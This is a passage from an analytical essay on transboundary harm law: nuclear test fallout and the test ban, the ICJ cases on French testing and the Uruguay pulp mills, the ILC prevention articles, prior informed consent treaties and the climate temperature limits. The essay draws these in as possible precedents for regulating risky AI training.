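Others think the usual method gives too low a figure. Casey-Maslen and colleagues stress that infants are about four times as sensitive to radiation as middle-aged adults, that women are more sensitive than men, and that the bomb-survivor data provide little information about radioactive material that people eat or breathe in. They also cite Alfred Körblein, who found more than 1.1 million excess infant deaths between 1950 and 2000 in the United States and five European countries. Körblein rightly urged caution, because he was measuring departures from a long-term trend and many things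 affect infant mortality.

Counting cases won't settle the dispute, because the extra cancers will never be statistically detectable, according to von Hippel, who accepts a toll in the millions. Sakharov thought the moral problem was worse because nobody could prove that radiation had caused any particular death, and so nobody could punish the "crime". He also rejected a popular comparison with car accidents, arguing that cars improve people's lives and that the law can hold careless drivers responsible when they kill someone. The victims of testing included people in neutral countries and people not yet born.

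### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Castle Bravo turned fallout into a worldwide political issue. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing a month later, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN an appeal from more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and found strontium-90 in them, which gave parents evidence they could easily understand.

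The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused their tests in late 1958, but the pause ended in 1961. In 1961 and 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States carried out 176 tests totalling 264 megatons, according to von Hippel. That is more than half the yield of all atmospheric tests. Sakharov had argued to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that some of the large tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

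The three governments had been trying to negotiate a ban on all tests. The talks stalled over underground explosions, because seismometers could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. Leaving underground tests out would avoid this problem, since other explosions were much easier to detect from a distance. Western governments had proposed this before, and Sakharov urged Soviet officials to accept it. Both sides were also readier for an agreement after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought them close to war. Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and Andrei Gromyko for the Soviet Union finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks in July 1963.

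The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. France and China refused to join. France had tested its first bomb only in 1960, and China, which had not yet tested one, denounced the treaty as an attempt by the three signatories to keep their monopoly. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, adding about 31 megatons of explosive yield.

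Public protest and the evidence on fallout explain why governments chose to ban atmospheric tests in particular. But neither had prevented the enormous tests of 1961 and 1962, when millions of people already knew about strontium-90. The option of testing underground probably had more influence on when the ban came, because it let the three governments end most of the fallout without giving up new weapons. The treaty did a great deal for public health but much less for disarmament, because testing continued underground, where about three-quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place.

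### Australia and New Zealand against France

France held 41 atmospheric tests in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. Fallout reached Australia and New Zealand, and in May 1973 both countries sued France at the International Court of Justice. Australia claimed that its people, like those of every other country, had a right to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests. It also made a narrower claim that France, by depositing fallout on Australian territory without Australia's consent, had violated its sovereignty and taken away its right to decide whether its people would be exposed to artificial radiation. This argument did not require proof that anyone had fallen ill. Australia's position was awkward because it had let Britain test nuclear weapons on Aboriginal land in the 1950s.

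France answered in diplomatic notes that the fallout was too slight to endanger anyone's health. It also said the court had no jurisdiction and refused to take part. On 22 June 1973 the court made an interim order, by eight votes to six, that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on either country while the cases continued. The judges thought it enough that the evidence did not rule out irreparable damage, and they made no finding that fallout had hurt anyone. This was a much weaker standard than the "clear and convincing evidence" of injury in the Trail Smelter award. France began another series of tests a month later, and New Zealand sent a frigate to the area in protest.

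In 1974 the French government began announcing that it would soon be able to test underground, and that the atmospheric tests that summer would be the last. On 20 December the court ruled, by nine votes to six, that these statements had ended the dispute. It held that a state can bind itself legally by a public promise if it intends to be bound, even when no other state has accepted the promise or given anything in return. As the court understood it, Australia and New Zealand wanted the tests stopped, and France was now bound to stop them, so the court saw nothing left to decide. It did not rule on whether the tests were lawful, or even whether it had jurisdiction.

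Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked for a declaration that atmospheric tests were unlawful. France's promise to stop testing could not provide that declaration, and France had never conceded that the tests were illegal. The dissenters seem right about what Australia asked for. France kept its promise, so the fallout on Australia and New Zealand ended, but other countries gained no rule they could use against the next state that wanted to test.

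New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, when France resumed underground testing in Polynesia after a three-year pause. The court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. Its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons did not settle the legality of the old tests. Individual victims have also struggled to get redress. France set up a compensation scheme in 2010 that covers its tests in both Polynesia and Algeria, but Casey-Maslen and colleagues report that only 2 of its 1,026 successful claims were Algerian. They also found that no regional human rights court has granted a remedy for harm from past tests.

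### Testing today

In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, AFP reported in January 2026 that only North Korea had tested since the 1990s. Its last test, in 2017, was underground. This restraint has looked less secure since October 2025, when President Trump said that the United States would resume testing to keep pace with other countries, though his energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

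The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, is the first treaty to require help for people harmed by nuclear tests, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*, no international body is responsible for helping affected countries deal with the long-term damage.

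Atmospheric testing is a closer precedent for frontier AI than the Trail Smelter, because a few governments exposed everyone on Earth to a chance of harm and no court ever ruled on whether imposing that risk was lawful. Fallout gave each of billions of people a tiny, separate chance of cancer, so if the straight-line model is right, many deaths were almost certain from the start. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, might never happen, or it might kill nearly everyone at once. In both cases, people who object beforehand cannot point to a victim. The 1973 order suggests that a court could still act on a possibility of irreparable damage, but the order was only temporary and France ignored it.

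## The Uruguay River pulp mills and the duty to consult

No treaty obliged the governments that tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere to consult the countries downwind, but Argentina and Uruguay had a treaty requiring consultation over the river between them. In 2003 and 2005, Uruguay approved two large pulp mills on its bank of the river without following the treaty's procedure, and Argentina sued. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate, but it found no unlawful pollution and let the one mill that had been built keep running.

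### Two mills at Fray Bentos

The treaty, the 1975 Statute of the River Uruguay, set up a joint commission known by its Spanish initials, CARU. A country planning works on the river first has to tell the commission, which has 30 days to make a preliminary judgement on whether the works could significantly damage the other country. If it decides they could, the country sends its neighbour the plans, and the neighbour normally has 180 days to reply. If the neighbour objects, the two countries have another 180 days to negotiate, and then either can go to the International Court of Justice.

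In July 2002 the Spanish company ENCE applied to build a mill near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos, across the river from the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) shows how little the commission learned before Uruguay approved the mill. Its president asked Uruguay for the company's environmental assessment in October 2002 and again in April 2003. In May 2003 Uruguay sent a summary written for the public. The commission asked for more in August and September. On 8 October Uruguay's delegates said a report would arrive very soon, and the next day Uruguay approved the mill. Argentina received the full assessment on 27 October.

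The two presidents met on the day of the approval. Argentina maintains that Uruguay's president promised not to approve anything until he had dealt with Argentina's concerns. Uruguay denies this and says the two agreed to handle the project outside the treaty procedure.

The Finnish company Botnia applied to build a second mill a few kilometres downstream in March 2004. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes it as one of the largest pulp mills in the world. The commission again asked for more information, and in February 2005 Uruguay again approved the project before the commission had finished its work.

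Talks between the governments failed in early 2006, and Argentina went to court that May. The judges refused its request to stop construction while they considered the case. Protesters from Gualeguaychú blockaded a bridge between the two countries for more than three years, and the judges also refused Uruguay's request for an order against the blockades. ENCE gave up its site in September 2006. Botnia's mill started production in November 2007, two and a half years before the judgment.

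### Procedure breached, pollution unproven

The court found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties. Uruguay should have informed the commission before issuing the first environmental approvals, and it should have sent Argentina the full assessments, through the commission, before deciding whether the mills were environmentally acceptable. Both companies had talked to the commission, but the court held that this could not replace information from the state. Uruguay had also allowed preparatory building work while it was still supposed to be negotiating. But once the negotiations had failed, it was free to build, even with a lawsuit pending.

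The court found, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its duty to protect the river. The judges examined the evidence on oxygen levels, phosphorus, phenols, dioxins, wildlife and air pollution, and each time decided that Argentina had not proved its case. Argentina had argued that, under a precautionary approach, Uruguay should have to prove the mill was safe. The court accepted that precaution might help in interpreting the treaty, but left the burden of proof on Argentina. It could not consider complaints about noise, smell or the look of the mill, because the treaty gave it no jurisdiction over them.

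Two of the dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, thought the court had handled the science badly. Argentina and Uruguay had each submitted thousands of pages of technical evidence, and the court assessed it without appointing its own experts. They also argued that when judges cannot easily tell whether an activity is harmful, a state's failure to follow the proper procedure should count as evidence that it did not take enough care. This is a good argument, because consultation is partly a way of finding out about harm, and a state that skips it makes harm harder for its neighbour to prove.

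Argentina wanted the mill dismantled. The court considered this inappropriate because Uruguay had breached only procedural duties, and held that a formal declaration of the breach was enough. Uruguay had suggested this remedy in its pleadings in case it lost on procedure. Argentina received no compensation, and the court saw no need to order Uruguay to promise not to repeat the breach. The court told both countries to keep monitoring the mill through the commission, and later in 2010 they agreed on joint scientific monitoring.

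The court held that an environmental impact assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" when a planned industrial activity might do significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource (quoted in the Climate Litigation Database). Like the no-harm principle, this duty does not depend on a treaty, so it matters far beyond this river. A state must carry out the assessment before the project goes ahead. But the court left the contents largely to each state's own law, so a neighbour can more easily complain about a missing assessment than about a superficial one.

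### The Commission's steps

The 1975 treaty covers only the Uruguay River. The fullest procedure for hazardous activities in general is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), which turn the broad duty of prevention into a series of steps. They apply to lawful activities that create a risk of significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences.

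The articles define that risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" and a high probability of lesser but still significant harm. A very small chance of significant but not disastrous harm is not covered. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious, which is a lower threshold than the one in the Trail Smelter award. Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer would have seen, so an activity can be covered even if its operators underestimated the danger.

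A company that wants to build a plant near a border and store a toxic gas there needs the host state's authorisation before it starts, and again before any major change, such as using a new technology on a large scale. Existing plants need authorisation too. If the company breaks the conditions of its authorisation, the state must act, and if necessary withdraw it.

The state must base its decision on an assessment of the harm the plant might do to people, property and the environment abroad. The company can carry out the assessment, but the state is expected to have an authority evaluate it and to accept responsibility for the conclusions.

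If the assessment shows a risk of significant transboundary harm, the host state must notify the states likely to be affected and give them the assessment and the technical information behind it. It must then wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorize the plant.

Any of the states involved can request consultations to seek acceptable ways to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. A state that was never notified can also start consultations if it has documented reasons to think it is in danger. During consultations that begin this way, the host state must, if asked, take feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

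The states are supposed to reach "an equitable balance of interests". The articles list things to weigh, without ranking them:

- how great the risk is, and whether anyone can prevent or repair the harm, including harm to the environment
- how important the activity is to the host state compared with the potential harm to its neighbours
- who is prepared to pay for prevention
- whether the activity would still be viable after paying for prevention, and whether the company could do it elsewhere or differently
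- what standards the neighbours apply to similar activities of their own

If the states cannot agree, the host state can authorise the plant anyway. It must still take its neighbours' interests into account, and they keep whatever legal rights they had.

The governments must also tell the people likely to be affected, on both sides of the border, about the activity and its risks, and find out what they think. After the plant opens, the states must keep exchanging information, and the host state must prepare for emergencies and report them immediately. It can withhold industrial secrets, intellectual property and information vital to national security, but it must cooperate in good faith and reveal as much as it can. The commentary suggests this includes a general description of the risk and of the harm another state might suffer.

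The articles bind states only where customary law contains the same duties, because they are not a treaty. The Commission recommended that states turn them into one, but the UN General Assembly only took note of them and later commended them to governments, and no treaty has followed.

Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju, who led the International Law Commission's work on the prevention articles from 1997, thinks that most of them are now part of customary international law. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, argues that courts have confirmed the duties to assess, authorise, inform, consult and negotiate in good faith. The case law supports him on assessing a risk and then notifying and consulting the states it threatens. There is less support for the fixed six-month wait and for public consultation. In the pulp mills case, Argentina relied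 on the article about informing the public, but the court held that it created no legal obligation to consult the people affected, though it found that Uruguay had consulted them anyway.

### Lake Lanoux and the missing veto

The rule that consultation gives neighbours no veto goes back to a dispute over Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees. Its water flowed down the River Carol into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. France planned to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and divert the water towards the River Ariège to generate electricity. A tunnel would return the same amount of water to the Carol before the river reached Spain. Spain argued that France needed its agreement under both an 1866 treaty and customary law.

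In the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), five arbitrators decided for France. They reasoned that if France needed Spain's consent, Spain could refuse for any reason or none, and France would lose the power to act on its own territory. They would accept such a large restriction on sovereignty only on "clear and convincing evidence", the same standard of proof that the Trail tribunal had required of a state complaining of injury.

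The arbitrators did not find that evidence. The 1866 treaty required France to give notice of works that might affect Spanish users. They reasoned that if the treaty's drafters had meant to require Spain's agreement, the drafters would not have bothered to mention notice, since nobody can agree to a plan without hearing about it. State practice also suggested that agreement was not required. An early draft of a 1923 convention on hydroelectric power would have required agreement between the affected states, but the negotiators replaced this with a duty to study projects together.

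The arbitrators required talks to be genuine. A state breaks its obligations if it walks out without justification, causes abnormal delays, ignores the agreed procedure or systematically refuses to consider the other side's proposals and interests. Talks can also change a project. In 1953 France intended to return only as much water as Spanish users actually needed. Spain objected, and by January 1954 France had decided to return all of it. Spain's objection was not the only reason for the change, because the French electricity company had offered full return in its original application in 1950. After the award, the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* made full return a binding commitment.

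Spain also worried that the dam would give France the physical power to cut off its water. The arbitrators answered that the law does not presume bad faith. They observed that technology was giving people more and more tools that could be used for good or ill, and that so far the risk of misuse had not made possessing those tools subject to the permission of the states they might threaten.

But the award is weaker authority for dangerous activities than its fame suggests. The arbitrators had already found that the scheme would not change the water reaching Spain, and Spain had not clearly argued that the works carried an abnormal risk, so the arbitrators were refusing a veto over a project that looked harmless. In 2001 the International Law Commission extended the no-veto rule to hazardous activities, because such activities are lawful and usually important to the host state's economy, and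 because a neighbour with a veto could block them in bad faith. It tried to balance this by requiring the host state to consult seriously.

### When states can refuse

Some treaties do let a state refuse a hazardous import. They require *prior informed consent*, which means the item may enter a country only after that country has been told of the danger and has agreed.

Under the Basel Convention (1989), a state must not let hazardous waste be exported until the importing state has consented in writing, and the states it passes through must normally consent as well. If nobody can dispose of the waste as agreed, the exporting state must make sure it comes back. Under the Rotterdam Convention (1998), countries decide in advance whether to accept each chemical on a shared list, and exporting states must make their companies follow those decisions. The Cartagena Protocol (2000) covers living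 modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds. Before the first shipment of an organism that will be released into the environment, the importing country gets a risk assessment and normally has 270 days to decide. Its silence does not count as consent, and it can refuse even when the science is uncertain.

Consent works here because an exporter is sending a particular product to a particular country. The exporter knows which government to ask, and customs officers can stop the shipment if that government refuses. A refusal also has limited effects on other countries. If Kenya turns down a pesticide, the manufacturer can still sell it in Brazil, and farmers in Kenya bear most of the consequences of going without it.

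A country cannot turn back fumes or fallout at its border as it can imported goods, so it can refuse them only by stopping the activity at its source, which stops it for everyone. If the risk is worldwide, the host state would need consent from all 192 other members of the United Nations. Even if each had an independent 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.99¹⁹², or about 15%. Real governments would not decide independently, and some would hold out for money or favours. In the nuclear tests case, Australia claimed that France needed Australian consent to deposit fallout on Australian territory. This would have created such a right to refuse, but the court never ruled on the claim.

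The Cartagena Protocol contains both approaches. A country can refuse a shipment of modified seeds, but if a modified organism escapes and might spread across a border, the country where it escaped only has to notify and consult the states at risk. The organism could be the same in both cases, and the accidental release might well be more dangerous.

Even the consent treaties have gaps. Adding a chemical to the Rotterdam list requires consensus, so a few exporting countries have kept chrysotile asbestos, a known cause of cancer, off the list since 2006. Countries can still ban it under their own laws, but the treaty doesn't oblige exporters to help them. The United States, which produces a great deal of hazardous waste, has signed the Basel Convention but never ratified it.

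### What happens when a state skips the steps

The Commission once considered an even weaker procedure. According to Pemmaraju, under an early outline, failing to take the required steps would not in itself have given another state any right of action. The Commission later dropped this provision, but the next official in charge of the project still thought that an affected state should get redress only if harm resulted.

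Two cases that the International Court of Justice decided together in December 2015 had similar outcomes. Costa Rica sued Nicaragua over its dredging of the San Juan River, which runs along part of their border, and Nicaragua sued Costa Rica over a road it had built beside the river. The court said that a state must first check whether its project carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment, and if the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult its neighbour. The court agreed with Nicaragua that the dredging carried no such risk, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out an assessment or consult Costa Rica.

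Costa Rica's road, by contrast, did carry a risk, and Costa Rica breached its obligations by starting to build without an assessment. It pleaded an emergency, but the court did not accept this. Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done significant harm, so the court declared the breach but did not order Costa Rica to pay compensation or restore the land. The court also declined to decide whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because notification depends on an assessment and Costa Rica had never done one. A state that skips the assessment may therefore avoid a ruling on the steps that follow it.

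In 2018 the court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 because Nicaraguan workers had cut down trees and dug channels on Costa Rican territory. The payment was for physical damage caused while violating Costa Rica's sovereignty, not for any failure to consult.

The Espoo Convention, which European states and Canada have used since the 1990s, has the most detailed rules. It lists projects, such as oil refineries and large power stations, that require an assessment if they are likely to cause significant harm across a border. The assessment must discuss alternatives, including not going ahead, and identify gaps in knowledge. The host state must give people in the affected country a chance to comment equivalent to the one its own public gets. It must take due account of their comments, but it makes the final decision.

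Lithuania used the convention to complain about a nuclear power station that Belarus was building at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. In 2019 the convention's members found that Belarus had broken the rules by, among other things, not properly justifying its choice of site. By then the reactors were nearly complete, and the first began supplying electricity in November 2020.

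States exposed to a danger from abroad are usually owed information and a hearing, but they seldom have a right to refuse it. Whether these duties apply to an AI training run is a separate question. If they do, the host state would have to assess the danger, share its findings and listen to objections before authorising the work, which is much more than most governments can now expect. The host could then authorise the work anyway, and a government that objected could only try to persuade it beforehand or sue afterwards.

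## The 2°C and 1.5°C climate limits

Consultation suits a danger that one country creates for its neighbours, but with climate change every country emits greenhouse gases and is harmed by the combined emissions. Governments therefore agreed on a worldwide limit in the Paris Agreement of 2015. They aimed to keep the global average temperature "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit the rise to 1.5°C. Eleven years later, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that exceeding 1.5°C was "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

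### An economist's rough guess

The idea of a 2°C limit came from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist. In the 1970s he spent a year at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, where he happened to share an office with a climatologist. In an interview with IIASA (2019), he recalled that he had known "a little bit, not much" about climate change before then. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, Nordhaus (1975) reasoned that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years, and that staying inside this range seemed a sensible first standard. His method, which he called "deeply unsatisfactory", took no account of what the damage would cost or who would suffer it.

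In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty that later agreements build on. It commits them to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but sets no temperature limit.

The German government's Advisory Council on Global Change proposed a temperature limit in 1995, for the first conference under the UN climate convention. It estimated that the average global temperature had varied between 10.4°C in the last ice age and 16.1°C in the warm period before it. It extended this range by half a degree at each end, which set the ceiling at 16.6°C, though a different margin would have changed the limit. The council put the current average at 15.3°C, so the world could warm by another 1.3°C, or about 2°C including the warming that had already happened.

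In June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers agreed that global warming should not exceed 2°C. They also wanted to keep carbon dioxide below 550 parts per million, but the two limits did not match. That concentration is about twice the pre-industrial level, and the UN's climate panel now estimates that a doubling eventually causes about 3°C of warming.

### The islands' objection

European governments saw 2°C as a strict demand on the big emitters. The Alliance of Small Island States, which has about 40 members, thought a 2°C limit meant accepting the loss of some of its members. Much of the land in Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Maldives is only a metre or two above the sea, and the sea will keep rising for centuries after warming stops. The alliance campaigned for a 1.5°C limit under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive", and by late 2009 more than 100 countries supported that limit.

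At the Copenhagen climate conference that December, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final terms of the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text. It recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Mohamed Nasheed, president of the Maldives, fought to keep a mention of 1.5°C. Mark Lynas, who was advising him, later wrote that China's negotiator wanted it removed and that Nasheed asked, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" The final text mentioned 1.5°C only in a promise to consider a stronger goal by 2015.

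Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan then objected to the accord in the full conference, partly because of its contents and partly because a small group had written it. Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, compared the money on offer to "30 pieces of silver". Nasheed urged the other countries to accept it, so even the island states were divided. Climate conferences decide by consensus, so with these objections the conference only "took note" of the accord.

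A year later in Cancún, governments made 2°C a formal goal under the convention. Only Bolivia objected, arguing that the pledges behind the text would allow about 4°C of warming. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican minister who chaired the talks, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared the text adopted. Governments also agreed to review the goal between 2013 and 2015, and to consider 1.5°C.

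### Two numbers in Paris

More than 70 experts took part in the review. The resulting May 2015 report rejected the idea that warming up to 2°C was safe. It described 2°C as a "defence line" and said less warming would be preferable, though the science on 1.5°C was less robust. Saudi Arabia resisted making this a formal conclusion.

At the Paris conference that December, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, led the push for a 1.5°C limit. As a nine-year-old he had seen the flash of the Castle Bravo test. His coalition included the European Union and, by the last days, the United States and Brazil. China and India did not join. A lower limit would allow fewer future emissions, which worried industrialising countries and oil exporters.

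Article 2 of the Paris Agreement sets the aim of "holding" warming well below 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. This was a compromise. Vulnerable countries wanted the 1.5°C limit in the treaty, and reluctant governments accepted it with weaker wording. The United States also obtained a sentence in the accompanying decision that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation.

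Governments then asked the UN climate panel to report on 1.5°C, so the full scientific comparison came three years after the choice.

### What the science could settle

The panel's 2018 report compared the two levels of warming:

| | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Further decline of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | more than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | about one a century | at least one a decade |
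| Insect species losing over half their range | 6% | 18% |
| Cut in carbon dioxide by 2030, from 2010 | about 45% | about 25% |
| Net-zero carbon dioxide | around 2050 | around 2070 |

It also estimated that sea level in 2100 would be about 10 centimetres lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, which would expose up to 10 million fewer people to the related risks.

These findings strongly support 1.5°C over 2°C, but they don't show that either is the right limit. Most reefs die at both, and 1.2°C would have been safer. Somebody has to decide how much loss to accept in return for cheaper energy and faster growth, and whose losses count most. The climate scientist Reto Knutti and three colleagues wrote in 2016 that no scientific assessment had clearly justified 2°C as a safe level and that science alone could not do so.

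Nordhaus later built a model that weighs climate damage against the cost of cutting emissions. By 2018, its best policy let warming reach about 3.5°C by 2100, far above the 2°C limit he had helped to inspire. In 2020, Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the model's climate science and damage estimates, and used a range of experts' views on how much weight to give future generations. Under most of those views, the best policy kept warming to 2°C or less. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about how much weight to give future people, which is a moral choice.

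A limit also needs a probability, since nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond to emissions. In 2021 the panel estimated how much carbon dioxide the world could emit from 2020 without passing 1.5°C: 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of success, 400 billion for 67%, and 300 billion for 83%. Choosing among these budgets means deciding how much risk of failure to accept, which Article 2 does not specify.

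### From degrees to tonnes

Warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted. The panel's best estimate is 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. A temperature limit therefore implies a *carbon budget*, the amount people can still emit before they reach it. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the panel's calculation went roughly like this:

- In the 2010s the world was about 1.07°C warmer than before industrialisation, which left 0.43°C.
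- Methane and other pollutants would use up about 0.1°C, leaving 0.33°C for carbon dioxide.
- 0.33 ÷ 0.45 = 0.73, so the world could emit about 730 billion tonnes.
- Countries had already emitted about 200 billion of those tonnes between the middle of the decade and the start of 2020.

That leaves about 530 billion tonnes, close to the panel's more careful figure of 500 billion. Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into 'Catastrophic Warming'* (2025) reports that by 2025 UNEP put the remainder at 130 billion tonnes, barely three years of emissions. More than half of the fall came from emissions, and the rest from revised estimates.

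Physics can determine the size of the carbon budget but not each country's share. Dividing 130 billion tonnes equally among 8.2 billion people gives each person about 16 tonnes. An average American, who emits about 14 tonnes a year, would use that up in little more than a year, while an average Indian would take about eight years. Dividing the budget in proportion to current emissions would give Americans a larger share, but counting past emissions would leave the United States with nothing.

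Governments have never agreed on a formula for dividing the carbon budget, and the facts behind one are also open to dispute. The UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a negotiating draft from the November climate conference, attributed about four-fifths of the total budget for 1.5°C to past emissions by developed countries. The IPCC gives the same fraction for the past emissions of all countries.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 allocated cuts, but only to richer countries. It required 37 of them and the European Union to reduce emissions by an average of 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified it, and China and India had no targets. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge, a "nationally determined contribution", and submits a new one every five years. Nearly every country joined, but the procedure doesn't ensure that the pledges together keep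 warming within the limit.

Global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to UNEP's October 2026 report, summarised in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If countries fully carried out their new pledges, emissions would fall by 11–15% by 2035, short of the 45% cut required by the most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible.

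Even on that path, warming has a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7–1.8°C, and only about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The path also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of current emissions. UNEP is unsure whether this is feasible.

UNEP puts the gap between pledges and the 1.5°C path in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes. Its report a year earlier put the gap at 23 billion, but the estimate fell only because UNEP changed the path. The old path assumed that cuts began in 2020, while the new one starts in 2025 and allows more warming. Measured against the old path, the gap would have grown to 25 billion tonnes.

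### The Antalya conference

The governments could next respond at COP31, the annual climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey. It ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without agreement on its main political text, the "Antalya pact". The European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours because it did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). In an earlier draft, governments would have resolved to bring warming back below 1.5°C "as early as possible within this century", but they adopted no such resolution because the pact was rejected.

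Accounts differ on who was to blame. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of countries blocked any language on fossil fuels, and a majority refused to accept a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, blame the European Union in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They report that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact, and that blocs with more than 100 members opposed the fossil fuel language. The European Union reportedly claimed 130 supporters. Neither count is reliable, because some of the blocs were divided.

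The conference still adopted several decisions, mostly limited or procedural, including on finance and support for countries hit by disasters. About 80 countries also signed a voluntary target for electrification. But governments could not agree on reforming how they make decisions, and postponed the question to the next conference.

### The International Court of Justice's opinion

Some of the vulnerable countries had also turned to the law. Vanuatu led a campaign, begun by Pacific law students, that persuaded the UN General Assembly in March 2023 to ask the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change and what follows if they fail. The court's answer, delivered on 23 July 2025, was only its fifth unanimous advisory opinion in nearly 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and other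 courts take them seriously as statements of existing law.

The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (UN General Assembly, 2025) concludes that 1.5°C is now the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". The judges accepted that Article 2 treats 2°C as the goal and 1.5°C as an additional effort. But the parties had resolved at conferences in 2021 and 2023 to pursue 1.5°C, and the judges treated those decisions as agreements on how to interpret the treaty. This reading is defensible but not the only possible one, because the 2021 decision also reaffirmed the original two-part wording.

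The parties share the goal as a group, so no single state breaks the law just because the world passes 1.5°C. But the goal does legally restrict each state's choice of pledge. The court held that each new pledge must go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", and that together the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It rejected several governments' argument that the content of a pledge was entirely up to them. A court with jurisdiction could order a state to replace an inadequate pledge. On UNEP's figures, the pledges together are plainly not enough to limit warming to 1.5°C, but this does not show which states are at fault.

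#### A stringent duty

The judges found a separate duty in customary law, the no-harm principle, which they traced to the Trail Smelter award. The court held that this principle protects the global climate, rejecting some governments' argument that it covered only direct harm from one country to another. It therefore also binds states outside the climate treaties, which have to show that their policies meet the standard. This matters for the United States, whose withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026.

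As with other transboundary harm, the standard is due diligence, but the court said the care required increases with the probability and seriousness of the harm. Since the science of climate change is well established and the harm severe, it called the standard "stringent". States need laws that can achieve deep and rapid emissions cuts, and they must monitor and enforce those laws. Rich countries are expected to do more than poor ones.

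Private companies produce most emissions, and some governments argued that states were not responsible for those emissions. The court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate companies under its jurisdiction. Emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself, but a state may break the law by failing to take appropriate action. The court's examples of such failures included subsidising fossil fuels and licensing exploration for them.

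#### Many contributors

The court also rejected some governments' argument that the law could not deal with harm from so many sources. Acts that are insignificant on their own can together create a risk of significant harm, and each state must consider the cumulative effect, even when its exact share is hard to identify. Scientists can estimate each country's past and present emissions, and an injured state may bring a claim against one wrongdoer without suing all the others.

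A state can be shown to have broken its duty without proof of damage. Causation must be proved only when a state seeks reparation, and that state must then show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the damage. The court rejected the argument that such a link is impossible to prove for climate change, as well as the argument that courts should presume the link exists.

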